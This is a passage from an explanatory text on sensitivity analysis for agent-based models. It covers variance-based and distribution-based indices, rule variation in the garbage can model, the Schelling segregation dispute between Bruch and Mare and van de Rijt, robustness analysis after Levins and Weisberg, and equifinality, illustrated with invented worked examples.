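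Norton and colleagues describe a method that treats survival and population size as separate problems. First, the modeler trains a support vector machine, a program that learns a boundary between two classes, to predict which parameter settings lead to extinction. A second surrogate then predicts population size in the region where the population survives. The modeler adds runs at the settings where the surrogate has made its largest errors, which are often close to the boundary.

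Researchers applied this method to the harvest model. To measure a parameter's effect on survival, they fixed it at one value after another, let the others vary, and took the difference between the highest and lowest probability of survival. For the energy cost of harvesting, the difference was 0.47. The rate at which food regrows had little effect on survival but had the largest effect on the size of the populations that survived. Raising the maximum amount an agent can harvest in a day made extinction less likely but made surviving populations smaller. A single index computed on the number of agents would have combined these two effects.

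Restricting the analysis to surviving populations makes the parameters depend on each other, even if the modeler drew them independently. Among the survivors, for instance, a high cost of harvesting tended to go with a high efficiency in turning food into energy, because agents with high costs but without high efficiency had mostly died out. This makes the indices in the second step harder to interpret, as with any dependent inputs. The modeler also has to know in advance which outcomes to separate.

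### Comparing whole distributions

Moment-independent measures compare the full distribution of the output before and after the modeler learns a parameter's value, without using moments such as the mean and variance. One version, which Emanuele Borgonovo introduced in 2007, measures how much probability has to shift to turn one distribution into the other. In the example above, the output is 50 half the time, and 0 or 100 a quarter of the time each. Learning that the setting is A moves half of the probability from 0 and 100 to 50. Learning that it is B moves half from 50 to 0 and 100. The parameter's index is therefore 1/2, although its first-order Sobol' index is 0.

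Another version uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable the output is:

```
entropy index = 1 − H(Y | X) / H(Y)
```

H(Y) is the entropy of the output, and H(Y | X) is the average entropy that remains once X is known. In the example, H(Y) is 1.5 bits. No uncertainty remains under A and one bit remains under B, so the average is 0.5 bits and the index is 2/3.

Distribution-based measures can also show which part of a parameter's range matters. In a simulation of coastal housing markets, variance-based indices showed that buyers' preference for living near the shore was important. A distribution-based measure showed that only very high and very low preferences changed the mix of housing.

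Entropy can also mislead, because it ignores the distance between outputs. If the runs under B ended with 49 or 51 agents instead of 0 or 100, the index would still be 2/3, even though the difference would hardly matter. Estimating a whole distribution at many settings also takes far more runs than estimating a mean, so modelers usually need a surrogate model. A moment-independent index is therefore most useful alongside a plot of the outputs.

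### Indices over time

A parameter can matter early in a run and lose its influence later. Most analyses can miss this because they use only the final state of a run, or an average over its last part. Hart and colleagues computed indices at successive times for a model of the chemical reactions behind a biological clock. They varied 15 reaction rates by up to 10 percent around their usual values and recorded how many molecules of one protein complex were present. With 400 settings for each of 200 seeds, this took 80,000 runs. Direct sampling with 1,000 rows per seed would have taken 3.2 million runs.

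At first, the rates at which the clock makes one of its two main proteins had the most influence. Later, the breakdown rates of the two proteins alternated as the most important parameter, in step with the clock's rhythm. A modeler who looked only at the final state would have named whichever breakdown rate mattered most when the run stopped.

*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) describes a faster way to follow a parameter's influence over time. Along with each quantity in the simulation, the program calculates its derivative, which is how quickly the quantity would change if the parameter changed slightly. These derivatives can help a modeler tune parameters, but like any analysis around a baseline, they describe the model only near one setting.

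In *Trajectory-based global sensitivity analysis in multiscale models*, Bazyleva, Garibay and Roy (2024) apply global sensitivity analysis to whole runs. They compress the output of each run into a few coordinates, then fit a polynomial surrogate to compute the indices. This avoids choosing a single moment to analyze, but an index for an abstract coordinate is harder to explain to a policymaker than one for the number of infections.

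### Sorting runs into patterns

If a modeler doesn't know in advance which outcomes a simulation can produce, an algorithm can group the runs. Rohr and Nardini (2025), in *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models*, did this with a simulation of a growing tumor, in which cells move, divide and die depending on the nutrients around them. One of their summaries of each run was the hourly count of each of four cell types, 964 numbers in total. They reduced these to a few combinations that captured most of the variation, then grouped runs with similar results into clusters.

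The method identified four typical patterns of growth and the parameter values that tended to produce each one. It classed four of the ten parameters as influential, a result similar to that of a Sobol' analysis. Rohr and Nardini also checked how much the pattern depended on chance. They assigned each parameter setting the most common cluster among five of its replicates, then tested whether the other five fell in the same cluster.

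Rohr and Nardini's largest sample had 54,450 runs, but it varied just two parameters at a time and left the other eight at baseline, so it would miss a pattern that appears only when three parameters change together. In the comparison, they also averaged the total-order Sobol' indices over all the numbers in a summary, so an hour when the tumors barely differ counts as much as one when they differ greatly.

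*Complementary Characterization of Agent-Based Models via Computational Mechanics and Diffusion Models* (2025) also argues for grouping runs by behavior, because Sobol' indices do not show how a model's behavior is organized. It proposes a framework but does not fully test it on a simulation.

### Inputs that exist only in some runs

The Saltelli design needs a value for every input in every run, but some inputs only apply when an agent makes a particular decision. In a farming simulation, the dose of fertilizer has no meaning if the farmer doesn't fertilize. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026) argues that variance-based analysis is inadequate for models with such optional operations, whose inputs also mix dates, doses, counts and types of fertilizer. If a modeler assigns a dose to farmers who don't fertilize and has the program ignore it,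 the index for the dose will depend on how often farmers fertilize in the sample, a frequency the modeler chose.

### How often modelers skip the analysis

Borgonovo and colleagues cite a survey of papers from 2009 and 2010 in which 12 percent of the simulation studies in the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* and 24 percent of those in *Ecological Modelling* included some kind of systematic sensitivity analysis.

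In a newer and larger survey, *All Models Are Wrong, But Can They Be Useful?*, Von Hoene, Von Hoene and colleagues (2025) reviewed 536 agent-based studies of COVID-19 published from 2020 to 2023. Of these, 209 (39 percent) described a sensitivity analysis. The share rose from 29 percent in 2020 to 41 percent in 2021 and then stayed at about that level. It was 42 percent among studies that claimed to be useful for policy or to other researchers, and 34 percent among the rest. Only 12 of the 536 described a framework that combined sensitivity analysis with code checks, fitting to data and comparison with reality.

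The two surveys don't show how much practice has improved, because the newer one counted any sensitivity analysis that a study described and the older one counted only systematic ones. The newer figures are also approximate, since pairs of reviewers agreed on average about 74 percent of the time when extracting data. Neither survey's figures show how many analyses were global. Norton and colleagues found few agent-based studies in biology and medicine that ran a global analysis directly on the simulation, which they attribute mainly to the computation the runs require. One study of a 14-parameter model of COVID-19 transmission applied Sobol' indices to only two to four of the parameters and still needed more than 10,000 runs.

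## How can behavior rules be varied as well as numbers?

Even studies that include a sensitivity analysis rarely test the behavior rules. Borgonovo and colleagues found that most researchers analyzing agent-based models change a few parameters, chosen without a formal procedure, and leave everything else as it is. Rule variation goes further by replacing behavior rules or other structural assumptions with alternatives.

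A modeler can treat the choice of behavior rule as a categorical input, whose values are labels in no particular order. Variance-based indices can handle this input because they don't need a numerical range. A first-order index depends on the average output at each value of an input, and a modeler can average all the runs that used one rule as easily as all the runs at one density. In the Saltelli design, the rule adds one column to the tables of settings, and the program runs the procedure that the label names. Morris screening is harder to adapt because it divides the change in output by the size of the step, and a switch from one rule to another has no size.

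Suppose agents harvest a shared resource, which collapses if they take too much. Under rule A, an agent harvests less when the resource looks scarce. Under rule B, it copies whichever neighbor harvested most. The table gives invented collapse rates at two population densities.

| | Low density | High density | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Rule B | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Average | 10% | 55% | 32.5% |

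If both rules and both densities are equally likely, the variance of the four collapse rates splits up as follows:

```
total variance                               1118.75
from the rule alone (averages 15 and 50)      306.25
from density alone (averages 10 and 55)       506.25
from their interaction                        306.25

rule:     first-order 0.27    total-order 0.55
density:  first-order 0.45    total-order 0.73
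```

A modeler who keeps rule A and varies only the density never sees a collapse rate above 20 percent. Switching to rule B at low density doesn't change the rate. A one-at-a-time test that starts from rule A and low density therefore misses the 90 percent collapse rate, which appears only when the rule and the density change together.

These indices depend on the list of rules, just as a parameter's indices depend on its range. Suppose the modeler adds a third rule that behaves exactly like rule A and makes all three equally likely. The first-order index for the choice of rule rises from 0.27 to 0.33 and the total-order index from 0.55 to 0.66, although the third rule adds no new behavior. Borgonovo and colleagues acknowledge that the set of possible procedures is infinite and, unlike an infinite range of numbers, intractable. An index for the choice of rule therefore measures how much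 that choice matters among the alternatives the modeler thought of.

### A rule that outranked the parameters

Borgonovo and colleagues applied this approach to the garbage can model, a classic simulation of how organizations make decisions. The 1972 article behind it pictured each occasion for a decision as a garbage can into which people have thrown problems, solutions and decision makers. In the version that the team used, four kinds of agents wander at random over a grid of 195 squares: participants, problems, solutions and choice opportunities, which are the occasions for deciding something. When at least one participant, one solution and one choice opportunity meet on a square, there are three possible outcomes:

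- If there is no problem on the square, the participants declare a decision that solves nothing. This is a decision by oversight.
- If there are problems, the program adds up the participants' abilities and multiplies the sum by the efficiency of the best solution present. If the result exceeds the total difficulty of the problems, the participants solve them. This is a decision by resolution.
- Otherwise the participants are stuck until another choice opportunity wanders in and carries off the hardest problem. This is a decision by flight.

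The team varied the rules for which participants, problems and solutions can take part in a choice opportunity. Anarchy places no restriction on them, while hierarchy gives everything a rank, so that a problem, for instance, can enter only choice opportunities that are no more important than it is. The modeler can impose hierarchy on each of the three separately, which gives three rules with two versions each.

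The team combined these rules with two values for the number of choice opportunities, 25 and 40, and three values for each of the six limits on ability, efficiency and difficulty. They ran every combination (a full factorial design) with 100 random seeds each. That made 2⁴ × 3⁶ = 11,664 settings and more than a million runs. On average, 65.4 percent of decisions were made by oversight, 24.3 percent by flight and 10.3 percent by resolution.

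The team then ranked the ten inputs by their influence on the share of decisions made by resolution, using first-order and total-order indices and two moment-independent measures. The rule for problems ranked first on all four. Switching it from anarchy to hierarchy lowered the average share of decisions made by resolution from about 11.5 percent to about 9 percent, because it left many participants in choice opportunities with no problem to solve. The number of choice opportunities ranked second, followed by the rules for solutions and participants. The six numerical limits mattered less than any of the rules. Narrow ranges could have made the limits look unimportant, so the team widened them almost as far as possible and reran the analysis. The findings did not change.

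Of the 45 possible interactions between two inputs, 43 were statistically significant, though a test on so many runs can detect very small effects. The strongest interaction, between the rule for problems and the number of choice opportunities, was large. Raising the number of choice opportunities from 25 to 40 increased the share of decisions by resolution in every setting when problems were hierarchical, but in only 47 percent of settings when they were anarchic. Overall, the claim that more choice opportunities lead to more solved problems failed in 26.5 percent of settings, but a modeler who had used only the hierarchical rule would have found no exceptions. By contrast, the team found no statistically significant exception to the claim that hierarchy among problems reduces decisions by resolution.

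A rule change that contradicts a principle of the model goes too far to count as sensitivity analysis. In the garbage can model, for example, participants work on whatever problems they stumble upon. Borgonovo and colleagues would therefore exclude a rule that assigned participants to choice opportunities so as to solve as many problems as possible.

A full factorial design also takes a lot of computation, since each added input with three values triples the number of settings. For slow simulations, the team suggests a fractional factorial design, which runs only a subset of the combinations but still lets the modeler estimate the interactions of interest. Varying the rules can save computation. If replacing a slow rule with a faster one barely changes the output, the modeler can use the faster one from then on.

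### Rules that switch other inputs on

Hierarchy and anarchy in the garbage can model use the same parameters, but many rules have parameters of their own, such as the fertilizer dose for a farmer who chooses to fertilize. A full factorial design would include many settings that differ only in the dose even though the farmer does not fertilize. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (October 2026) introduces a method for inputs that exist only when another choice activates them.

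The research team applied it to MAELIA, a detailed simulation in which weather, soil, crops and farmers' work affect one another daily. They studied winter wheat on a single plot and described each growing season with 14 inputs. Two of these, the number of times the farmer tills the soil (zero to two) and the number of fertilizer applications (zero to three), determine which of nine other inputs exist. For example, the dose of the third application exists only if there are three applications. The remaining three inputs, the sowing date, sowing depth and harvest date, always exist. The team drew 5,000 schedules that followed this structure and ran each one over ten years of weather.

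The method compares the runs in pairs and measures whether schedules with similar inputs tend to have similar results. The statistic it uses is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which can detect curved and threshold-like relationships that an ordinary correlation would miss. To compare schedules in which an input may be missing, the team needed a definition of similarity:

- If neither schedule includes a third application, they count as identical in its dose.
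- If only one schedule includes it, they count as completely different.
- If both include it, their similarity depends on how far apart the two doses are.

With 14 inputs there are 16,383 single effects and interactions. To reduce this number, the team first trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees fitted to random parts of the data, and dropped the inputs that barely improved its predictions. They then divided the measured dependence into shares for single inputs and for combinations of up to four. These are not shares of variance, so their values cannot be meaningfully compared with Sobol' indices.

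For nitrogen leaching out of the soil, the fertilizer doses together accounted for 46.9 percent of the dependence and the timing of the applications for 23.7 percent. For the change in soil carbon, the most influential single input was the harvest date, with 25.8 percent. For the wheat yield, the doses accounted for about two-thirds, and the ranking of the three doses depended on how the team counted:

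| Application | Schedules that include it | Share for its dose, all schedules | Share for its dose, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 19.0% | 6.6% |
| Second | 50% | 20.6% | 16.1% |
| Third | 25% | 8.7% | 28.0% |

An input that is missing from most schedules can't have much influence across all of them. The correction divides each share by the proportion of pairs in which both schedules include the application (one in sixteen for the third application), then rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. The uncorrected figure shows what drives yields across the whole sample, while the corrected one suits a farmer who has already decided to fertilize three times. However, the correction magnifies any sampling error in the share for a rare input.

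It is hard to say how accurate these shares are. The paper does not compare them with Sobol' indices, on the grounds that those indices are unsuited to optional inputs. That is a fair objection, but the method could have been tested on a small formula with the same branching structure, whose true shares can be worked out by hand.

The study also left out the farmers' own decision rules. MAELIA's farmers normally decide when to act based on the soil, the crop and the weather forecast. To control the schedules exactly, the team replaced them with farmers who carry out a fixed list of dated operations. The shares therefore measure how much the contents of a schedule matter, but not how much the rule a farmer uses to choose it matters.

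### Does segregation need a threshold?

A well-documented dispute over a behavior rule concerns Schelling's model of segregation. His agents follow a threshold rule, so a neighborhood where 45 percent of residents are like them is as bad as one where 5 percent are, and all neighborhoods above half are equally good. *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (Bruch and Mare, 2006) tested whether segregation depends on the rule having a threshold.

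They built a city of 250,000 dwellings, 15 percent of them vacant, with equal numbers of black and white agents spread evenly at the start. One randomly chosen agent at a time compares its present home with all the vacant ones and picks one at random, with better odds for the more attractive locations:

```
P(agent picks location j) = exp( β·F(qj) ) / Σk exp( β·F(qk) )

threshold rule:   F(q) = 1 if q is at least 1/2, otherwise 0
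linear rule:      F(q) = q
```

Here qj is the share of the agent's own group among the neighbors of location j, and the sum runs over all available locations. The parameter β sets how much the choice depends on preferences rather than chance. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very high values the agent always picks the most attractive location.

Bruch and Mare measured segregation with the index of dissimilarity, the fraction of one group that would have to move for every district to have the same mix as the whole city. It ranges from 0 in a perfectly mixed city to 1 in a completely segregated one. After a million steps, the threshold rule at β = 1 produced about as much segregation as Schelling's original rule, under which agents never choose a location below their threshold. A staircase rule, which divides neighborhoods into ten levels of attractiveness, produced less. With the linear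 rule, the index stayed at about 0.1.

They attributed this to a process they called a cascade toward integration. Occasionally, a white agent moves by chance into a mostly black neighborhood. Under the linear rule, the neighborhood becomes slightly more attractive to other white agents and slightly less attractive to the black agents already there, so a few more white agents move in and the effect builds. Under the threshold rule, one arrival changes nothing unless it pushes the neighborhood past the halfway mark.

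Bruch and Mare then examined which rule real people follow. In surveys of the Detroit area, interviewers had shown residents cards depicting neighborhoods with different racial mixes and asked whether they would move in. In 1976, 71 percent of white respondents would have moved into a neighborhood that was 7 percent black, about half into one that was 21 percent black, 26 percent into one that was 36 percent black and 16 percent into one that was 57 percent black. The share declined gradually, with no sharp drop. Bruch and Mare concluded that high segregation occurs only when preferences follow a threshold, and that because real preferences don't, preferences alone may not be enough to explain segregation in American cities.

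The result did not hold up when van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2007), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, tried to reproduce it. Their first objection was to the value of β. If half of the vacant homes are above an agent's threshold, then at β = 1 the agent picks one below it 27 percent of the time, which is about midway between choosing at random and following Schelling's rule. Bruch and Mare had written that the linear rule gave similarly low segregation for values of β from 5 to 55. In the new simulations it produced strong segregation at all of these values, and more than Schelling's rule at β = 55. The linear rule prevented segregation only at β = 1 and, trivially, at β = 0, where agents choose at random.

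Van de Rijt and colleagues first suspected their own program. They had written it twice, in different languages and with different programmers, and both versions gave the same results. But both relied on the same reading of the original article, so a misunderstanding would have affected them equally. They therefore turned to a version of the model so small that they could solve it with algebra. It has two neighborhoods, and m is the share of white agents living in neighborhood 1, which by symmetry is also the share of black agents living in neighborhood 2. Under the linear rule, the next value of m is:

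```
m(next) = exp(β·m) / ( exp(β·m) + exp(β·(1 − m)) )
```

Starting from complete segregation at m = 1, the formula with β = 1 gives 0.73, 0.61, 0.56, 0.53 and so on toward an even mix. With β = 3 it gives 0.95, 0.94 and then 0.93, where it stays. The change happens at β = 2. Below that value an even mix is the only steady state, and above it an even mix is unstable. The same calculation for the threshold rule, where the formula is simply exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1) as long as each group keeps its majority, allows a direct comparison:

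| β | Steady value of m, linear rule | Steady value of m, threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The two rules lead to very different outcomes when preferences are weak and to nearly the same outcome when they are strong.

Mare acknowledged the error to van de Rijt and colleagues. In their reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, Bruch and Mare (2008) wrote that they had found a mistake in their code while preparing it for public release. They withdrew their results for the linear rule at higher values of β. They also withdrew the conclusion that mattered most for real cities, because the corrected program produced high segregation from the preferences in the Detroit survey.

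Bruch and Mare defended the claim that the shape of preferences matters, and they found a weakness in the critics' result. Van de Rijt and colleagues had stopped their runs after a million steps, as in the original study. When Bruch and Mare extended the runs to around 20 million steps at β = 55, segregation under the linear rule reached its maximum after about 3 million steps, while segregation under the threshold rule kept slowly catching up. Agents who follow the linear rule always prefer a neighborhood with more of their own group, so they keep sorting themselves. Agents who follow the threshold rule are indifferent between neighborhoods that are 60 percent and 90 percent their own group, so they add to segregation only when they leave a neighborhood where they are in the minority. The critics had mistaken faster segregation under the linear rule for more segregation. Bruch and Mare did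 not run the threshold rule until it fully settled, but the two-neighborhood model also gives no sign that the linear rule ends up with more segregation.

The two sides also disagreed about populations that prefer diversity. Van de Rijt and colleagues gave agents a linear preference that peaks at an even mix and slightly favors their own group otherwise. When preferences were strong, the city still segregated. Bruch and Mare replied that the peak was unrealistically sharp, because a single arrival makes a perfectly mixed neighborhood less attractive. At least 85 percent of black respondents in the Detroit survey were willing to live in neighborhoods anywhere from 29 to 86 percent white. When Bruch and Mare gave every agent these respondents' preferences, the index of dissimilarity stayed at about 0.1. A flat region in the preferences again changed the outcome, this time by keeping the city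 mixed.

One modest original claim held up. When β is below about 5, a threshold rule produces more segregation than a linear one. Van de Rijt and colleagues called the cascade toward integration at very low values of β "a significant discovery." The broader claim, that strong segregation *requires* a threshold, was wrong. As in the invented table of collapse rates, the effect of the rule depends on a parameter, which a test at a single value of that parameter can't show.

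How much the surviving claim matters for real cities depends on what value of β is realistic. Bruch and Mare had estimated white respondents' preferences from a separate survey of several cities, and these correspond to a β of about 11.5, where both rules produce segregation. But they count every influence on where people move other than preferences about race, such as air quality or distance from the beach, as part of the randomness, which would lower β. Van de Rijt and colleagues object that such features stay the same from year to year and so would keep people where they are, whereas the random term in the model changes every time an agent chooses.

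### A tipping point that survived simplification

Some patterns hold up under much larger changes. Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues studied a simulated economy called Mark I in *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models* (2013). Firms in Mark I hire workers, set prices and borrow from a bank to pay wages. With their settings, unemployment stayed low as long as the bank's baseline interest rate was below about 2.1 percent. Above that, production collapsed and nearly everyone lost their job.

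Gualdi and colleagues suspected that the cause was an imbalance between hiring and firing, since expensive loans prevent firms from hiring as many workers as they want but don't stop them from firing. To test this, they built a much simpler model, Mark 0, with no interest rate, no separate banks, and all households treated as a single pool of savings and spending. Each firm closes only a fraction of the gap between its production and the demand for its goods, and that fraction can differ between hiring and firing. Suppose a firm closes 30 percent of the gap when hiring and 50 percent when firing. If it is ten workers short in one quarter and has ten too many in the next, it hires three and then fires five. Workers who lose their jobs also spend less, which lowers demand for every firm's goods.

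The tipping point was still there. Below a critical ratio of the hiring fraction to the firing fraction, the economy collapsed into full unemployment, and above it, most or all people had work. Mark 0 has nine parameters besides the number of firms, and the others changed where the tipping point was but did not remove it. It also survived several changes to the rules:

- In Mark I, the team changed how the bank sets the rate for each firm and how firms cut back their borrowing when loans become expensive.
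- They rewrote Mark I so that the total amount of money stays constant.
- In Mark 0, they let firms raise and lower wages. This added inflation in the healthy economy and deflation in the collapsed one but left the overall picture much the same.

Another pattern in Mark 0 was more sensitive to changes in the rules. When the limit on firms' debt was neither very low nor very high, the economy had almost full employment interrupted by sudden waves of bankruptcies. These crises appeared in the version where households bore the entire cost of failed firms, and disappeared when the probability that households had to pay for a failed firm fell to about 81 percent or below. They also disappeared when firms paid out at least a quarter of their profits and cash reserves to households.

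In all these versions, firms still respond to last quarter's demand with simple rules of thumb and look no further ahead. Gualdi and colleagues limit their claims to the models they studied and say the results don't necessarily apply to real economies.

### What agreement among models can show

Biologists and philosophers have long argued about whether agreement among models is evidence about the world. The biologist Richard Levins gave the standard argument that it is. Every model of a complicated system contains false simplifications, so it is hard to know whether a result comes from the essential parts or from the simplifications. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" and proposed building several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. If they lead to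 similar results, the shared result is what he called a robust theorem.

His example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning that they come to live in a wide range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two types of environment, a model with a continuous range of environments, and a model of a single gene with two variants. He used the first two to find the best possible population and the third to work out how genes limit what evolution can achieve, so their agreement doesn't depend on ignoring genetics.

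Levins also gave an example in which agreement between models proves little. In the standard equation for population growth, a population that can grow faster is smaller on average in a changing environment, and a quite different model of many predators and prey gives the same result. But in both models, the same number sets how fast a population recovers when it is small and how fast it crashes when it is too large, an unintended assumption that may not be true of real species. Levins showed that the result can easily reverse if predators remove a constant fraction of the population. If they remove 0.1 per unit of time, a population with a growth rate of 0.5 settles at 80 percent of what its environment can support, and one with a growth rate of 1 settles at 90 percent.

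The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober later raised this weakness as an objection to Levins's whole approach. Their 1993 paper, *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, argued that models can agree because they share a false assumption, in which case the agreement reflects the models and not the world. If we know that at least one model in a set is true, they said, then anything all the models imply must be true. But if we know that all of them are false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement is no evidence. Modelers are almost always in one of these last two situations. Orzack and Sober also objected that Levins seemed to offer a way to confirm a claim without looking at any data.

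In *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, Levins (1993) answered that they had analyzed finished models, while he had written about model building as a continuing process. He maintained that an inference becomes more reliable when several models jointly support it. He also denied wanting to replace observation, and argued that it guides the choice of the shared assumption and later tests the predictions. He thus answered the charge of ignoring data, but he did not explain how much agreement among models strengthens an inference when their shared assumption is in doubt.

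The philosopher Michael Weisberg gave a more precise answer. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, accepts that the objection is valid for arbitrary sets of models and argues that it misses what a robust theorem says. He uses a classic model of predators and prey, in which V is the number of prey and P the number of predators:

```
prey:        dV/dt = r·V − a·V·P           average V = m / (a·b)
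predators:   dP/dt = b·a·V·P − m·P         average P = r / a
```

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, and b is the rate at which they turn prey into offspring. Suppose a and b are both 0.1, r is 1 and m is 0.5. The populations then average 50 prey and 10 predators. A pesticide that harms both species, lowering r to 0.8 and raising m to 0.7, increases the average number of prey to 70 and reduces the average number of predators to 8. Ecologists call this effect the Volterra principle.

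The model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall forever. When Weisberg adds a limit on how many prey the environment can support, the endless cycles vanish, but the Volterra principle still holds. With a limit of 200 prey, for instance, the averages go from 50 prey and 7.5 predators to 70 prey and 5.2 predators. The principle also holds in a third model, where each predator can eat only a limited number of prey.

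For Weisberg, a modeler who finds a shared result must also find the common structure that produces it, say what this structure corresponds to in the world, and work out what would stop it from producing the result. The resulting theorem is that, other things being equal, the result follows if the common structure is present. The evidence for the theorem comes from earlier successes in describing populations with equations of this kind, so agreement among the models identifies the theorem but does not confirm it. Orzack and Sober's worry then becomes a factual question about whether the system under study has this structure.

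The segregation dispute fits this form. Under both threshold and linear rules, the city will segregate if agents' preferences for their own group are strong compared with chance and they can move freely. To apply this claim to Detroit, we would need evidence that residents' preferences are that strong, which the surveys partly provide, and that nothing else interferes, such as lenders who decide where people can buy. For the simulated economy, the corresponding question is whether real firms are slower to hire than to fire, and running more versions of Mark 0 can't answer it.

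Weisberg also thinks that, when it is impractical to check for the common structure directly, finding it in every member of a sufficiently varied set of models makes it very likely that the real system has it too. This is the least convincing part of his account. Modelers choose which models to build, and they tend to start from existing ones, as Gualdi and colleagues did when they derived Mark 0 from Mark I. A structure can appear in every model because it was easy to program or because the modelers had all read the same paper.

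## How can different rules produce the same pattern?

Levins counted agreement among different models as a reason to trust their shared result. But this agreement is a problem, known as equifinality, for a researcher who wants to know which rule people actually follow, because a pattern that several rules produce isn't enough to identify the right one.

### From sea urchins to rivers

The idea has roots in biology. In *General System Theory*, Von Bertalanffy (1968) wrote that in a closed system, which is isolated from its surroundings, the starting conditions fix the outcome. If a planet were in a different place today, it would be in a different place next year. An open system, such as a living thing, can reach the same final state from different starting points and in different ways. His main example came from the biologist Hans Driesch, who had found that a normal sea urchin can grow from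 a whole egg, from either half of a divided egg, or from two eggs fused together. Driesch thought that no physical law could explain this and that something like a soul must guide the embryo toward its goal.

Von Bertalanffy replied that any open system that settles into a steady state must behave this way. Even a water tank does if 10 liters flow in and a tenth of its contents flows out each minute. The tank settles at 100 liters, where inflow and outflow are equal, whether it starts empty or with 500 liters.

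Geomorphologists, who study landforms, also use the term equifinality for similar landscapes that arose through different processes. The hydrologist Keith Beven brought it into environmental modeling in 1993. A hydrological model predicts a river's flow from rainfall, and modelers adjust its parameters until the predictions match the measured flow. In *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, Beven (2005) argues that for any reasonably complex model, acceptable fits occur throughout the parameter space, not only near the best one. The model usually has more parameters than the flow record can determine. The modeler also sees only the combined effect of errors in the rainfall data, the flow data and the model itself. With imperfect data, other models would fit about as well as even a perfect one.

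Some hydrologists, including a group at the University of Arizona, preferred to improve methods for finding the single best parameter set. Beven objects that the best set can change with the data or the measure of fit, so a modeler has no strong reason to keep only that one and discard many others that are nearly as good.

Von Bertalanffy's equifinality is a property of the system itself, as when a sea urchin develops from any of three different beginnings. Beven's concerns how we represent a system. A river basin works in only one way, he notes, but it is unclear which representation of it to choose. Both kinds occur in agent-based models, but it is Beven's that limits what a modeler can learn from a good fit.

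### Parameters, rules and outcomes

Freer and Beven (2001), in *Equifinality, data assimilation, and uncertainty estimation in mechanistic modelling*, distinguish many acceptable parameter sets within one model structure from many acceptable structures. The predator and prey equations that Weisberg used give an example of the first. The average number of prey depends on the product of a, the rate at which predators catch prey, and b, the rate at which they turn prey into offspring, so doubling a and halving b leaves it unchanged. Someone who counted only prey could never separate these two settings, however long they counted, but counting predators as well would separate them, because the average number of predators depends on a but not on b and halves when a doubles.

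A rule or parameter value is identifiable if the available data could, in principle, distinguish it from the alternatives. As the example shows, identifiability depends on both the model and what researchers measure.

Equifinality of rules is harder to detect, because competing rules may have no parameters in common. In the two-neighborhood version of the segregation model, strong preferences lead to 99 percent separation under both the linear rule and the threshold rule. A modeler who searches the parameters of only one rule will not learn from that search that the other produces the same separation.

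Multifinality is the reverse of equifinality. *Causal ABMs*, by Valogianni and Padmanabhan, defines it as the same agent-based model producing different data in different runs. For example, when food spread at a rate of 0.15 in the harvest model, some replicates ended with about 100 agents and others with none.

Multifinality also makes it harder to test a model against history, which happens only once. Most runs of a true model may miss the actual course of events, and a false model may match it by luck. Chen (2013), in *A theoretical framework for conducting multi-level studies of complex social systems*, points out that we don't know how probable a one-off event was, so a simulation that reproduces it supports few strong conclusions. Valogianni and Padmanabhan suggest that modelers look for a set of plausible causal models instead of the single best one. They illustrate this with news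 sharing on a social network, but admit that the computation is still too demanding for general use.

### Why it happens

Chen notes that modelers usually describe the macro level with variables that aggregate the states of the agents. Totals leave out detail about individual agents. If ten agents together take 60 units of something, each may have taken 6, or one may have taken all 60. There are about 57 billion ways to divide 60 whole units among ten agents, all with the same total.

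The environment can also limit the outcome so tightly that behavior has little effect on it. If the land can feed only so many people, farmers with many different habits will end up with about the same population. Even a program that placed households at random would reach a similar population if it let them multiply until the food ran out.

Finally, many starting points can lead to the same stable state, as in the water tank. Under the linear rule with β at 3, the two-neighborhood city ends with 93 percent of white agents in one neighborhood, whether 60 percent or all of them start there. An observer who sees only the final state can't tell whether the groups drifted apart or began completely separated, perhaps by law.

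### A shared stock with two explanations

In this invented example, ten agents share a stock of 100 units of a resource such as fish. At the start of each round the stock regrows by 50, and then the agents harvest. If the stock reaches zero, it cannot regrow.

In population A, the agents are greedy and each takes 6 units a round. In population B, each agent wants only a fair share of the regrowth but believes the regrowth is 60 units, so it also takes 6. Both populations remove 60 units a round and only 50 regrow, so the stock falls by 10 a round and runs out after ten rounds. A complete record of what every agent took in every round would be the same for both, so more detailed data of this kind would not help tell them apart.

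The difference appears when someone publishes the true regrowth. The agents in B then take 5 each, and the stock stops falling. The agents in A take as much as before, because their rule doesn't depend on regrowth.

| End of round | No announcement, A or B | Announcement after round 4, A | Announcement after round 4, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
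| 8 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on the decision. An enforced limit of 5 units per agent saves the stock in both populations, so an official can impose one without knowing why the agents overharvest. The official would need to know the reason to plan an information campaign.

Sensitivity analysis can't settle the question. Suppose one team models population A and another models population B. Both let the regrowth vary from 40 to 60. The first team varies the amount each agent grabs from 5 to 7, and the second varies the believed regrowth from 50 to 70. The output is the change in the stock per round:

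```
model A:   change = regrowth − 10 × (amount each agent grabs)
model B:   change = regrowth − (regrowth the agents believe in)
```

In both formulas, the quantity after the minus sign is equally likely to fall anywhere from 50 to 70. The outputs therefore have the same distribution, and each input accounts for half of the variance. One team reports an index of 1/2 for greed, and the other an index of 1/2 for mistaken belief. Both are correct, because an index measures how a model's output responds to its inputs, not how closely the model resembles the real population.

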